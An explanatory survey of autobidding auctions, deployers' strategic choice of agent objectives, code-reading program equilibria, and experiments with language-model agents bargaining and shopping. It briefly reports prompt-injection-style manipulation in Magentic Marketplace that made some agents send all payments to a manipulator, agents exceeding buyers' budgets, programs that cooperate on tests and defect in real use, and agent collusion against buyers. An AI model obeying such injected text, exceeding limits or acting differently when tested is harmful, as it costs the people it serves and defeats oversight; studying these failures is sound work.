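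Firms that care about profit still have several reasons to use value maximisers. An advertiser may find it hard to put a money value on a click or a new customer. Another explanation in the survey is a principal-agent problem within the firm. Management can't fully trust the marketing department to weigh costs the way management would, so it sets a clear target and asks for as many sales as possible within that target.

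### Changing the auction

Researchers have looked for auction rules that waste less when bidders are value maximisers. The table gives bounds from the survey, most of them for agents with target returns but no budgets.

| Auction | Price of anarchy |
|---|---|
| Second-price | 2 |
| First-price, with a separate bid for each slot | 2 |
| The same, with some profit maximisers among the bidders | 2.188 |
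| First-price, with one multiplier per bidder | 1 |
| Randomised truthful auction, two bidders | about 1.9 |
| Randomised first-price auction, two bidders | 1.8 |
| Second-price, with predicted values as reserve prices | 2 − *γ* |
| Second-price, with reserve prices and boosts | 2/(1 + *γ*) |

In the two-slot example, a first-price rule doesn't help if A can bid separately for each slot, because A can bid a cent for slot 1 and just over $10 for slot 2. If A has to use one multiplier for both slots, raising its bid on slot 2 also raises what it pays for slot 1. Any multiplier above 1 would make A spend more than the value of what it wins, so its highest bid for slot 2 is $1 and B gets the slot.

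Budgets can undo this. Suppose an advertiser has $10 to spend on 100 identical slots worth $1 each, and a rival bids $0.50 for every one. With a multiplier just above 0.5, the advertiser would win all the slots and owe more than $50, while with a lower one it would win nothing. *Efficiency of Non-Truthful Auctions in Auto-bidding with Budget Constraints* (2023) studies agents with both budgets and target returns, for which the loss from using one multiplier can grow in proportion to the number of bidders. Kroll and colleagues proved that the price of anarchy under the same rule is 2.188 when the bidders are profit maximisers with budgets, so the loss depends on the bidders' objective as well as the auction format.

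Randomised auctions sometimes give a slot to the runner-up when the top two bids are close. A's $11 bid could then lose to B's $10, so A would have to outbid B by more to be sure of winning. No one has yet found a randomised auction that guarantees better than 2 for every number of bidders.

The last two rows use the platform's predictions. Suppose the platform predicts each advertiser's value for every slot, and each prediction is at least *γ* times the true value but never above it. The platform sets this prediction as the advertiser's personal reserve price. With *γ* = 0.8, A has to pay $8 for slot 1, which leaves it only $2 to spare. It can no longer afford $10 for slot 2, so B wins that slot and welfare is $20. But if slot 2 were worth $2 to B and almost nothing to A, A could still just afford it. Welfare would then be about $10 instead of $12, a ratio of 1.2, which equals 2 − *γ*.

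A boost is an amount the platform adds to a bid when ranking it. *Towards Efficient Auctions in an Auto-bidding World* (2021) shows that boosts of *c* times each advertiser's value guarantee (*c* + 1)/(*c* + 2) of the best welfare, or two thirds with *c* = 1. In the example, B's score for slot 2 would be $10 + $10 = $20, so A would have to bid more than $19. As *c* grows, the guarantee approaches 100%, but bids matter less and the platform in effect assigns slots by its own predictions.

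A platform might instead keep the second-price rule and try to steer agents towards a better equilibrium. Anagnostides and colleagues proved that this is NP-hard in general, as is even deciding whether any equilibrium achieves noticeably more than half of the best welfare. Their proof links many small auctions much like the two-slot example, so that finding a good equilibrium requires solving a hard computational problem. In real advertising markets, good equilibria may be easier to find than in these constructed cases, and welfare losses may be far below one half.

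The survey reports one attempt to get closer to typical conditions by using artificial data designed to resemble real advertising auctions. First-price auctions produced the most welfare and profit, followed by the generalised second-price auction, in which each winner pays the next bid in the ranking. VCG, which extends the second-price rule to several slots, came last. The advantage of first-price auctions shrank as agents used more separate multipliers, which fits the theory.

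Platforms have also changed their auction rules in practice. Google's Ad Exchange moved to first-price auctions in September 2019, according to *Efficiency of the First-Price Auction in the Autobidding World* (2022). But published field evidence tends to compare bidding programs rather than auction rules. For example, the trade publication PPC Land reports that a new bidding model raised sales by 4.65% on Alibaba's shopping site Taobao. This result comes from Alibaba itself, and it doesn't show how much value the auction wastes or whether another rule would waste less.

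### When the platform also runs the bidder

Advertisers used to bid through independent companies called demand-side platforms. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes how Google and Meta have been taking over both the selling and the buying side, replacing much of what these platforms offered with their own automated bidding. The same firm may now predict what an ad slot is worth to an advertiser, choose the advertiser's bid, run the auction and collect the payment.

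The two-slot example shows why this is a conflict of interest. In the table's first-price row, each agent is assumed to bid as high as its rule allows.

| Arrangement | Welfare | Platform's revenue | Advertisers' profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-price, A maximises profit | $20 | $1 | $19 |
| Second-price, both maximise value | $11 | $10 | $1 |
| The same, with reserve prices at 80% of value | $20 | at least $16 | at most $4 |
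| First-price, one multiplier each | $20 | $20 | $0 |

When A switches from maximising profit to maximising value, welfare falls by $9 and the platform's revenue rises by $9. The two remedies restore the lost welfare but give most or all of it to the platform. The price of anarchy doesn't measure how welfare is divided between the platform and advertisers, because payments don't affect welfare. Liquid welfare is defined as the most revenue a seller with full information could collect, so an auction can score perfectly while leaving advertisers nothing beyond their targets.

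A platform that knows an advertiser's target also knows how much more it can charge. In the second row, A spends $10 and could spend another $1 without missing its target. If the platform enters a fake bid of $1 on slot 1, A pays $11 for $11 of value, and A's report shows that the agent met the target. *Foundations of Platform-Assisted Auctions* (2025) sets out conditions for an auction that would rule out such manipulation. Honest behaviour would have to be most profitable for the platform and the seller acting together, and also for the platform acting with a limited number of buyers.

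None of this shows that platforms enter fake bids. But in 2020 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority warned that a platform with market power might use reserve prices or automated bidding to extract more money from advertisers. It also reported that 90–100% of UK advertisers on Facebook used the default automated bidding, which didn't let them set a maximum bid.

Platforms and advertisers can also disagree about what counts as good bidding. *PlatformBid* (2026), a test environment for bidding programs built from a platform's perspective, enforces minimum prices and treats it as a problem when agents lower their bids together to reduce costs. An advertiser would be pleased with the same behavior if it got the same slots for less.

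Advertisers can do worse by following a platform's bid recommendations, even when they choose the final bid themselves. A Chinese platform for local services recommended bids to wedding businesses in one city but not in others. Researchers who worked with the platform found that some advertisers followed the recommendations even though other bids would have served them better.

Automated bidding can also affect shoppers. *Automated Targeted Bidding for Sponsored Ads on E-Commerce Platforms* is a theoretical analysis of a system, offered by Amazon and other sites, in which agents adjust a seller's bid to each shopper's predicted likelihood of buying. Sellers may respond by raising their product prices to reduce competition for ads, in which case the ads do not necessarily lead to more purchases.

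A target can also protect an advertiser from the platform. The survey cites work by Perlroth and Mehta on platforms that can change the rules after seeing the bids, for example by raising a reserve price. A profit-maximising agent has to bid very low to guard against this, and even a profit-seeking advertiser does better with an agent that follows a target. The platform also earns more, so the popularity of targets isn't by itself evidence that advertisers are being exploited.

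Independent bidding agents would remove part of the conflict, but they may lack the platform's data on users and so predict sales less accurately. Advertisers can also split their spending among several platforms, which gives each platform a reason to offer better terms. *Platform Competition in the Autobidding World* (2024) notes that a single platform can maximise both welfare and revenue with a first-price auction if each agent uses one multiplier. It also found many cases with two competing platforms in which a second-price auction earns a platform more, whichever format its rival uses.

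In theory, an advertiser on several platforms can get the best overall result by choosing the right budget for each. If it sets only a target return for each, it may do far worse, because the best plan may accept a poor return on one platform in exchange for a good one on another. It may also gain by entering a target other than its real one, even in a second-price auction with its own bidding agent.

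## Choosing an agent's objective to gain an advantage

An advertiser that enters a false target gives its bidding agent a goal that the advertiser does not share. The advertiser can still benefit, because rivals respond to what the agent does, and the gain from their response can exceed the loss from the agent pursuing the wrong goal.

Hadfield and Koh trace this idea to the economist Thomas Schelling, who argued in 1960 that delegating to someone with different incentives can bring a strategic advantage. In bargaining, the best delegate is often someone less desperate to reach agreement. The machine hour in the earlier example was worth $1.50 to its seller and $5 to its buyer, so if the firms bargain directly, they might meet halfway at $3.25. If the buyer instead sends an agent that can't pay more than $2, and the seller knows nobody can raise this limit, the seller does better to accept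 $2 than to keep the hour. The buyer then gains $3 instead of $1.75.

The seller can use the same tactic. If its agent can't accept less than $4.50, the two agents never agree, and the firms lose the $3.50 that the trade would have created. Hadfield and Koh suggest modelling this as a "preference selection game", in which people choose their agents' reward functions and the agents then bargain. They warn that the game could become a race to the bottom. A written instruction may be too weak to fix an agent's objective in this way, since telling language models to bargain hard has had little effect in experiments.

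### Two sellers and a bonus for sales

*Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* (Fershtman and Judd, 1987) applied the idea to firms whose owners care only about profit but can reward their managers for sales as well as profit. Each manager knows how the other firm rewards its manager before deciding how much to sell.

Suppose two deployers, A and B, sell the same product through software agents. The profit on each unit (its price minus its cost) is 9 minus the total quantity sold. If A sells *a* units and B sells *b*, A's profit is *a*(9 − *a* − *b*). An agent that maximises this sells *a* = (9 − *b*)/2. If both agents do this, each sells 3 units at a profit of 3 per unit and earns 9.

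Now A's deployer changes its agent's objective to include a bonus of *s* per unit sold. The bonus is only a number in the program, so the deployer doesn't pay it to anyone.

1. A's agent maximises *a*(9 − *a* − *b*) + *sa*, so it sells *a* = (9 + *s* − *b*)/2.
2. B's agent still maximises profit and sells *b* = (9 − *a*)/2. It cuts its sales by half a unit for every extra unit that A sells.
3. Together, these equations give *a* = 3 + 2*s*/3 and *b* = 3 − *s*/3, with a profit per unit of 3 − *s*/3.
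4. A's real profit, which leaves out the bonus, is (3 + 2*s*/3)(3 − *s*/3) = 9 + *s* − 2*s*²/9. It is largest when *s* = 2.25.

B's deployer can add a bonus too. If B's bonus is *t*, A's real profit becomes (9 + 2*s* − *t*)(9 − *s* − *t*)/9, and A's best bonus is (9 − *t*)/4. B's deployer faces the same problem, so both deployers choose a bonus of 1.8.

| Who adds a bonus | A sells | B sells | Profit per unit | A earns | B earns |
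|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 | 9 |
| A alone (2.25) | 4.5 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 10.125 | 5.06 |
| Both (1.8 each) | 3.6 | 3.6 | 1.8 | 6.48 | 6.48 |

Both deployers would prefer the first row to the last, but neither can return to it alone. If A dropped its bonus while B kept one of 1.8, A would earn only 5.76. Buyers benefit because they get 7.2 units instead of 6 and pay 1.2 less per unit. Their gain exceeds the sellers' loss, so welfare rises from 36 to 38.88.

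The advantage depends on having at least one rival to influence, but not too many. A single seller's best bonus is zero. The bonus each seller would choose falls to about 0.8 with ten sellers and about 0.09 with a hundred, and Fershtman and Judd proved that it disappears as the number of sellers grows.

### When sellers choose prices

The bonus raises A's profit because B sells less when A sells more. If the sellers instead offer different products and choose prices, some of A's customers move to B when A raises its price, and B can then profitably raise its own price too.

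Suppose each seller's sales equal 4, minus its own profit per unit, plus two thirds of its rival's profit per unit. Two profit-maximising agents each charge 3 above cost, sell 3 units and earn 9, as before. Here A's deployer wants a less aggressive agent, so it subtracts about 0.76 from the agent's objective for each unit sold. The agent raises its price to 3.43 above cost, and B's agent responds by raising its own to 3.14 above cost. A now earns 9.14. B earns more, 9.88, because it benefits from A's higher price while undercutting it.

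If both deployers choose the best penalty, 0.8 per unit, both agents charge 3.6 above cost and each deployer earns 10.08. This time the deployers gain at the buyers' expense. Letting deployers choose their agents' objectives can therefore make a market more or less competitive, depending on what kind of decision the agents make.

### What rivals have to know

The bonus helps only if the rival reacts to it. Suppose A adds a bonus of 2.25, but B's agent has no information about it and still sells 3. A's agent sells 4.125, the profit per unit falls to 1.875, and A earns 7.73 instead of 9.

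The objective must also be hard to change in secret. Once B's agent has cut its sales to 2.25, A would do best to remove the bonus secretly. Its agent would then sell 3.375 and earn 11.39, instead of 10.125 with the bonus. If B's deployer expects this, it will ignore A's announcement, and both agents will go back to selling 3.

Fershtman and Judd thought managers' contracts met these conditions reasonably well. Firms seldom change such contracts, so rivals can learn the terms from repeated dealings, and every owner wants its rivals to know them.

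An owner could protect itself by ordering its manager to sell exactly 3 units. The rival then can't influence the manager, and the rival's best quantity is also 3. But a fixed order works badly when demand is uncertain. The owner then wants the manager to respond to conditions, and the rival can exploit that flexibility.

Software is better than people at holding an unusual objective, such as increasing sales, because it doesn't have to be paid to pursue it. A deployer can also publish its agent's code, whereas there is no way to publish a manager's thoughts.

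Software makes it harder to prove that an objective will last. A firm can edit a program in seconds without telling anyone, or publish one program and run another. Even a language model's real instructions give a rival only a rough guide to its behaviour. A platform could help by recording each agent's objective and limiting how often deployers may change it. Otherwise, rivals have to infer the objective from the agent's behaviour.

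### Misreporting a value to one's own agent

Learning agents don't need this inference because they adapt directly to a rival's actions. *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) considers deployers who each enter a private number, such as a cost, into a learning agent and then let the agents play many rounds. The agents minimise regret, meaning that in the long run each does about as well as if it had played the best single action in every round.

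One of their examples is the two-seller market above in different units. A deployer that understates the unit cost to its agent by 2.25 gets the same result as one that adds a bonus of 2.25. If both deployers misreport, each understates its cost by 1.8 and earns 6.48. Each deployer enters its number once, so the model doesn't cover a deployer that corrects its number after its rival has adapted.

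Misreporting can also leave both deployers better off than honesty would, as it does in another game that Kolumbus and Nisan analyse. In a third kind of game, one deployer wants the agents' actions to match and the other wants them to differ. Each can gain by misreporting if the other is honest, but when both misreport in equilibrium, they get the same payoffs as if both had been honest.

In auctions, the result depends on the payment rule. *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) studies two agents that bid repeatedly for identical items. In the main simulations, each agent keeps a weight for every possible bid, raises the weights of bids that would have done well, and is more likely to pick bids with higher weights.

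Suppose one deployer values the item at 0.4 and the other at 0.5, and the auction uses the second-price rule. If both report honestly to their agents, the first deployer always loses. If the first reports a value of 1 instead, its agent soon learns to bid above 0.5 every time. The other agent then loses no matter what it bids, so it has nothing more to learn and keeps spreading its bids between 0 and 0.5. These losing bids set the price, which averages about 0.27. The first deployer gains about 0.13 per auction, and the item goes to the deployer that values it less.

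An honest bid is still best in any single auction. The exaggeration works because it stops the rival's agent from learning to bid its full value, and a larger exaggeration stops it sooner.

Under the first-price rule, the same lie would lose money. An agent with a value of 0.5 learns to bid close to 0.5, because that bid would have won whenever its rival bid less. The rival has to bid slightly more to win, and it pays what it bids. A deployer that values the item at 0.4 but reports 1 would therefore lose about 0.1 per auction. Deployers do best by reporting their values honestly in the first-price auction, which is the result people expect from a second-price auction.

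| Rule | Best report to one's own agent | Average price when the agents' values are 1 and 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Second-price | Often an exaggeration | About 0.27 |
| First-price | The real value | About 0.5 |

The first-price result covers only agents that rarely repeat actions that have done clearly worse than others, and its proof assumes that the agents' pattern of bids settles down. The second-price result does not hold if the agents first bid at random for a long period, because they then learn to bid truthfully. Kolumbus and Nisan expect the seller to lose less revenue when there are many advertisers whose values vary.

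Deployers also stop reporting honestly in a first-price auction when it sells two advertising slots at once. One deployer exaggerates as much as possible and the other understates a little. Together they keep 89% of the total value, and the auctioneer gets 11%, compared with the 31% it gets when both report honestly. *Games with Payments between Learning Agents* (2024) shows that the seller's revenue may even fall to zero if learning agents can pay each other during a second-price auction.

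### Choosing the agent itself

A deployer chooses an agent's model, tools and prompts as well as its goal, and the best choice may depend on what others deploy. Madmon and Tennenholtz (2026) call this an agent design game in *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*. The deployers are the players, and each one's payoff is what it can expect to get when the chosen agents interact.

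In one example, two firms' agents bargain over a contract. Each firm can use a strong, expensive model or a cheap one. The second firm can also give its agent a tool that looks up market prices. The tool improves the deal but shifts bargaining power towards the second firm. The table shows three of the eight combinations.

| Agents deployed | First firm | Second firm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cheap, with the tool | 3.90 | 3.90 | 7.80 |
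| Both strong, without the tool | 3.91 | 4.23 | 8.14 |
| Both cheap, without the tool | 4.62 | 3.85 | 8.47 |

Whatever the other firm does, the first firm does best with the cheap model, and the second does best with the cheap model and the tool. They end up in the first row, although both would earn more in the second row. If the bargaining platform bans the tool, they move to the third row. Their total payoff rises by 0.67, but the second firm loses 0.05, so it might oppose the ban. Madmon and Tennenholtz chose the formulas behind these payoffs to illustrate the problem, so we can't use the figures to judge how large it is in practice.

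A platform can sometimes steer deployers by promising a bonus it never has to pay. Suppose two deployers must each choose between free-form language and a structured format for their agents' messages. If both choose language, they earn 5 and 3, and if both choose the structured format, they earn 3 and 5. If they choose differently, each loses 2. The platform promises a bonus of 8 to any deployer that chooses language while the other does not. With this promise, language is the better choice for each deployer whatever the other does, so both choose it and no bonus is due. As with a seller's bonus, the promise works only if the deployers believe it.

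Madmon and Tennenholtz also built a game from recorded bargaining between 13 language models. They took each model's average result against every other model and asked which models two deployers would pick. In the only equilibrium, the deployer whose agent makes the first offer picks Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the other picks Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If the platform limited both deployers to Gemini models other than Gemini 1.5 Flash, total welfare would rise by about 11%. Allowing Gemini 1.5 Flash as well would add an equilibrium in which welfare is lower than with no limit.

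A second scheme keeps all the models available. The platform recommends a pair of models and gives vouchers if both deployers follow the recommendation. This would raise welfare by about 30% and would be expected to cost the platform 10% of the original welfare. These figures were calculated from averages, without trials in which deployers knew about the scheme, and the models are now old. The Gemini example also shows how sensitive the result is to the exact list of models.

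Madmon and Tennenholtz acknowledge that intervention can discourage innovation and that some deployers may lose from it. A platform's operator may also have its own interests. For example, a developer that ran the bargaining platform would profit from a rule requiring deployers to use its models, whether or not the rule raised welfare.

### Agents that read each other's code

Deployers can avoid some of these bad outcomes without a platform if their agents can inspect each other. The standard test is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) uses a version in which each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other loses 1. Defecting is better whatever the other player does, so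 in a single round both defect.

In 2004, Tennenholtz studied what happens when each player submits a program that can read the other's code. One such program cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of itself and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, each gets 2. If one player switches to any other program, the opponent's program defects and the player who switched gets at most 0, so neither gains by switching. Tennenholtz called such a pair of programs a program equilibrium.

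The two sellers could use the same method. Each could submit a program that sells 2.25 units if the other program is identical and 3 units otherwise. Each deployer would then earn 10.125, compared with at most 9 from switching to another program. Only 4.5 units would be sold, so to the buyers, the programs' cooperation would be collusion.

Cooperating only with exact copies is fragile, because two programs that behave identically will defect against each other if one has an extra space in its code. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) analyses a program that instead cooperates if it finds a mathematical proof, within a set length, that the other program will cooperate with it, and defects otherwise. No opponent can exploit this program, because it never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

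It is less obvious what two copies of this program will do, since each seems to be waiting for the other. The argument that they cooperate uses a result in logic called Löb's theorem:

1. If a short enough proof that they cooperate exists, both programs find it and cooperate.
2. The proof system that the programs use can itself establish step 1.
3. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove "if this statement is provable, it is true" can also prove the statement. A proof of cooperation therefore exists, and both programs find it, provided they search far enough.

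If a program instead cooperates unless it can prove that the other will defect, two copies of it defect, by the mirror image of the same argument. Duclaux and colleagues proved that when this program meets the original, it cooperates and the original defects. It sounds more generous than the original, so a deployer could easily misjudge it by reading its description.

Mutual defection remains an equilibrium even when programs have full access to each other's code. Duclaux and colleagues therefore took eight programs and simulated populations in which programs with higher payoffs became more common. Every population they sampled ended in full cooperation. With a set of ten programs, 97.5% of populations did. These figures depend on which programs the researchers included, and none of the programs was a language model.

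Deployers rarely show each other everything about their programs. When the researchers gave programs only partial information about their opponents, cooperation generally increased with the amount of information, except in some narrow ranges where the programs had little. The researchers also proved that if each deployer can change what its program does without changing what the other side observes, the stable outcomes are the same as in the ordinary game, so both programs defect in the prisoner's dilemma.

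Letting a rival test the agent doesn't necessarily solve this, because a deployer can write a program that cooperates on every test case and defects elsewhere. Duclaux and colleagues point out that testing deters the use of such a program only if it can't tell the tests from a real transaction.

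## Language-model agents that bargain and buy for people

The deployer of a pricing agent can state its goal as a number by entering a cost or a bonus. Someone looking for a second-hand desk usually can't, because they won't think of some of the things that matter to them until they see the desk. Language models can take such a request in ordinary words, bargain with a seller's agent and pay. Experiments in 2025 and 2026 tested how good the resulting deals are.

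### From a wish to a purchase

The agent first has to find out what the person wants. *The Coasean Singularity?* distinguishes two ways this can fail. People may be unable to state their preferences in full, or the agent may misunderstand what they do state. The risk grows with the number of things the person cares about. Someone selling a home mostly wants a high price and a quick sale, while a buyer may care about the commute, the schools, the layout and many other things.

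The answers then have to become instructions. "A desk for up to $200" leaves out that the buyer would rather have a plain one for $120 than a handsome one for $190. Developers may also add their own instructions. In *BazaarBench* (2026), a simulated marketplace for trade between private individuals, the standing instructions direct each agent to maximise its deployer's gain and not to treat the other side's convenience or feelings as its objective. Those instructions would misrepresent the wishes of a seller who wants to stay on good terms with a colleague who is buying.

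The agent sees only the listings its search returns, and a listing may not mention that the desk wobbles. A shopping platform's own agent may also ignore rival sites. Independent agents can search more widely, but only on sites that let them in. In March 2026, a federal judge in California temporarily barred Perplexity's shopping agent from Amazon, according to LaMontagne's *How AI Agents for Commerce Could Shape Future Markets*.

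During negotiation, both agents conceal their limits on purpose, and if both hold out for too much, the desk stays unsold.

Finally, the agent commits its deployer to the deal, so the person loses the chance to notice something wrong at the last moment. The agent could ask for approval first, but asking every time would save the person little effort. A mandate, a signed record of what the agent may buy and within which limits, can prevent an unauthorised purchase, but it can't include a preference that the person never mentioned.

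### Anthropic's office market

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents carried out all five steps with real belongings. In December 2025, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, recruited 69 employees in its San Francisco office and gave each a budget of $100. Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should bargain. Their answers shaped the agents' instructions. The agents then posted listings, made offers and closed deals on the office chat system without consulting anyone.

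Anthropic ran four copies of this market at once. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest, instead. Participants learned about this only after completing a survey. One of the all-Opus markets was the real one, and people afterwards exchanged the goods their agents had traded in it. More than 500 items were on offer there, and the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

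The table shows how the two models' results differed. The p-value is the chance of a difference at least this large if the choice of model had no effect, and researchers usually call a result significant when the p-value is below 0.05.

| Measure | Opus compared with Haiku | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per participant | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Chance of selling an item | 6.6 percentage points higher | 0.057 |
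| Price when selling the same item | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Price when buying the same item | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |
| Satisfaction with a deal, on a scale of 1 to 7 | 0.22 higher | 0.378 |

The average price was about $20, so the stronger model was worth roughly an eighth of that to a buyer or a seller. One broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did.

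These price differences only move money between participants. Extra deals could raise welfare, but Opus agents may have won some of them at the expense of people with Haiku. The four markets produced 782 deals, an average of about 196 each. The real market, where everyone had Opus, had slightly fewer than average, so it isn't clear that the stronger model increased trade overall.

People with the weaker model did not seem to notice their disadvantage. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated deals by Opus at 4.05 and deals by Haiku at 4.06. Of the 28 participants who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results from Opus and 11 preferred their results from Haiku. This is weak evidence either way, since the difference would have been significant only if at least 20 had preferred Opus. These participants saw their results from all four markets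 side by side, whereas someone who gets $38 for a bike in an ordinary market never finds out that another agent would have got $65.

Telling an agent to bargain hard had no significant effect. Items from sellers who gave such instructions sold for about $6 more, but these sellers had also asked for about $26 more in their interviews. Once Anthropic accounted for this, the difference was no longer significant. Buyers who gave such instructions didn't pay less either. The agents could follow instructions about style, and one bargained throughout as a down-on-his-luck cowboy at its deployer's request. Anthropic notes some tension with a 2025 study by Imas, Lee and Misra, in which people's prompts did affect how well their agents performed.

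One participant's agent bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned. It had judged his taste very well, but its instructions didn't include the fact that he didn't need another. A better negotiator would have paid less for the snowboard but still bought it.

The participants were volunteers who worked together at the company that makes the model, and they spent money it had given them. Only 52 of the 69 finished the survey. The price estimates cover completed deals, so they may overstate Opus's advantage if it was also better at finding good opportunities. The experiment also had no market in which employees bargained for themselves, so we can't tell whether the agents did better than their deployers would have. Still, 46% of those asked said they would pay for such a service.

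### Stronger and weaker bargainers

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had already found that the choice of model affects prices. They had nine models bargain as buyers and sellers over real products, including cars, electronics and homes. The seller's agent knew an estimate of the wholesale cost, and the buyer's agent had a budget.

When two copies of the strong model DeepSeek-R1 bargained, buyers got an average discount of about 6% from the list price. Replacing the buyer's agent with a weaker model raised the price by 1% to 2%, while replacing the seller's agent with one lowered it by 7% to 14%. When the price falls, the seller's profit falls by a larger percentage because its costs stay the same. If a shop pays $80 for a product and sells it for $94, a price cut of 10% reduces its profit from $14 to $4.60.

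Within one family of Qwen models, larger models got better deals, but *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) found no consistent link between size and performance across the models it tested. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of procurement contracts, found that more capable models captured more of the possible gains and were better at avoiding contracts that left their side worse off. Deployers therefore have good reason to test how well a model bargains, but can't judge this by its number of parameters.

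Some agents in Zhu and colleagues' experiments also exceeded the buyer's budget. Qwen2.5-7B did so in 11.8% of cases and GPT-3.5 in 6.3%, compared with 2.7% for o3 and 0.4% for GPT-4o-mini. Payment software could block such purchases with a spending cap, but a cap doesn't prevent a bad deal within the budget. When buyers had a budget 20% above the list price, several buyers' agents revealed it early. Sellers' agents then asked for more than the list price, and the buyers' agents accepted.

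Buyers with larger budgets also bargained less. Average discounts were almost 9 percentage points smaller with the largest budget than with the smallest. Part of this gap is unavoidable, because an agent with less money than the list price can only buy at a discount. But agents with ample budgets tended to accept the first price they could afford, even though they were told to get the lowest price possible. A deployer might therefore pay less by entering a budget below the real one, at the risk of missing a worthwhile purchase.

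Other negotiations went on too long. People stop haggling partly because their time is valuable, but some agents kept asking for discounts until they reached the 30-round limit, even after the seller had named a final price. This was most common among weaker models with low budgets.

### Choosing among many sellers in Magentic Marketplace

Besides bargaining with a seller, a buyer's agent also has to find the right one. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), most of them at Microsoft, built a simulated market where customers' agents search for businesses, exchange messages with the businesses' agents, receive proposals and pay. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses, either Mexican restaurants or building contractors. All the data were artificial.

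Each customer wanted one to three items and one or two extras, such as outdoor seating. The customer's gain from a purchase was

*U* = *V* × *F* − *P*,

where *V* is the value of having the request met, *F* is 1 if the purchase meets all of it and 0 otherwise, and *P* is the price. The researchers set *V* at twice the average price of the items.

Suppose the items cost $11 on average, so *V* is $22. A customer gains $12 by buying from a suitable restaurant that charges $10, or $9 from one that charges $13. A customer who buys from a restaurant that charges $9 but has no outdoor seating loses $9. The best achievable welfare is the total gain when every customer buys from the cheapest business that meets the whole request.

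GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to this optimum when agents received the three best matches for each request. Welfare was lower when agents had to search for themselves. The commercial models still did better than a rule that chose the cheapest business with the right menu but ignored the extras, so asking questions helped. The table shows how much the models differed.

| Test | Better results | Worse results |
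|---|---|---|
| Welfare lost when a search returned 100 businesses instead of 3 | GPT-4o: 4.3% | GPT-5: 44%; Claude Sonnet 4: 65.4% |
| How often the agent chose the first proposal | GPT-4.1: 60% with contractors | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5: 100% in some conditions |
| Resistance to manipulative business descriptions | Claude Sonnet 4.5: almost unaffected | GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20b and Qwen3-4B: often sent every payment to the manipulator |

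Most models contacted only a few businesses however many search results they saw, although more results should help an agent that compares them. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted every business it saw, but this did not improve its results. Bansal and colleagues suggest that long lists lead agents to talk to unsuitable businesses, whose proposals may then arrive first. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning in this test, so its result may understate its ability.

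The preference for the first proposal appeared in every model. Third proposals were rarely chosen, and the first had an advantage of 10 to 30 times in most cases. Always taking the first proposal hurts customers only when the offers differ in value. Suppose three suitable restaurants would give a customer gains of $12, $9 and $6, and they reply in random order. A customer whose agent always takes the first proposal gains $9 on average, a quarter less than the best offer would give. Restaurants would also gain more from replying quickly than from improving their food.

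This resembles the race for speed on stock exchanges, and batching might help here too. The marketplace could hold all proposals for a minute and then deliver them together in random order. An agent might still favour the first proposal in the batch, but a business couldn't get that place by being fast.

The manipulation tests used false credentials, false claims of popularity, alarming claims about competitors, and text written to look like instructions to the agent. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted most of these, although the strongest fake instructions sometimes worked on Gemini. Bansal and colleagues attribute the welfare losses in their market to agents' mistakes, not to conflict between the agents' incentives and their deployers'.

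Nobody appears to have repeated the whole experiment with models from 2026, but later tests still find related problems. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) found that shopping agents strongly favoured options that came first. *PriceBench* (2026), a test of booking agents, treats sensitivity to order as something a model must overcome before anyone can measure its preferences.

### What shopping agents pick

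In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) studied product choice in isolation. They showed agents a mock shopping page with eight products in two rows of four and asked them to pick one for a typical person. Across thousands of trials, they randomly varied the products' positions, prices, ratings, review counts and labels.

They then estimated a score for each product, *U*, as a sum of terms for these features. In their model, the chance that the agent chooses a product is *e*ᵁ divided by the sum of *e*ᵁ over all eight products. The price term is −*b* times the logarithm of the price, where *b* is positive. If a feature adds *a* to the score, the seller can multiply its price by *e*^(*a*/*b*) and remain just as likely to make the sale. For Claude Sonnet 4, an "Overall Pick" label from the platform adds 1.060 and *b* is 1.623, so the seller can multiply its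 price by *e*^0.653, or 1.92. The table gives the price increases that the estimates imply.

| Change to the listing | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves from the bottom row to the top | 113% | 91% | 17% |
| Gets an "Overall Pick" label | 92% | 65% | 138% |
| Rating rises by 0.1 stars | 35% | 67% | 28% |
| Number of reviews doubles | 19% | 37% | 17% |

A better rating or more reviews might justify a higher price, but a place in the top row is little evidence about the product. Agents still favored certain positions when they were told to ignore position, and when a plain list of data replaced the page. GPT-4.1 favored the first column, Claude the two middle ones and Gemini the right-hand side, so a seller's best position depends on which model the buyer uses.

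The agents also sometimes failed to choose the cheapest of otherwise identical products. GPT-4.1 made this mistake about 9% of the time when prices differed only slightly. Such mistakes were less common when the price gap was larger, and newer models generally made fewer of them.

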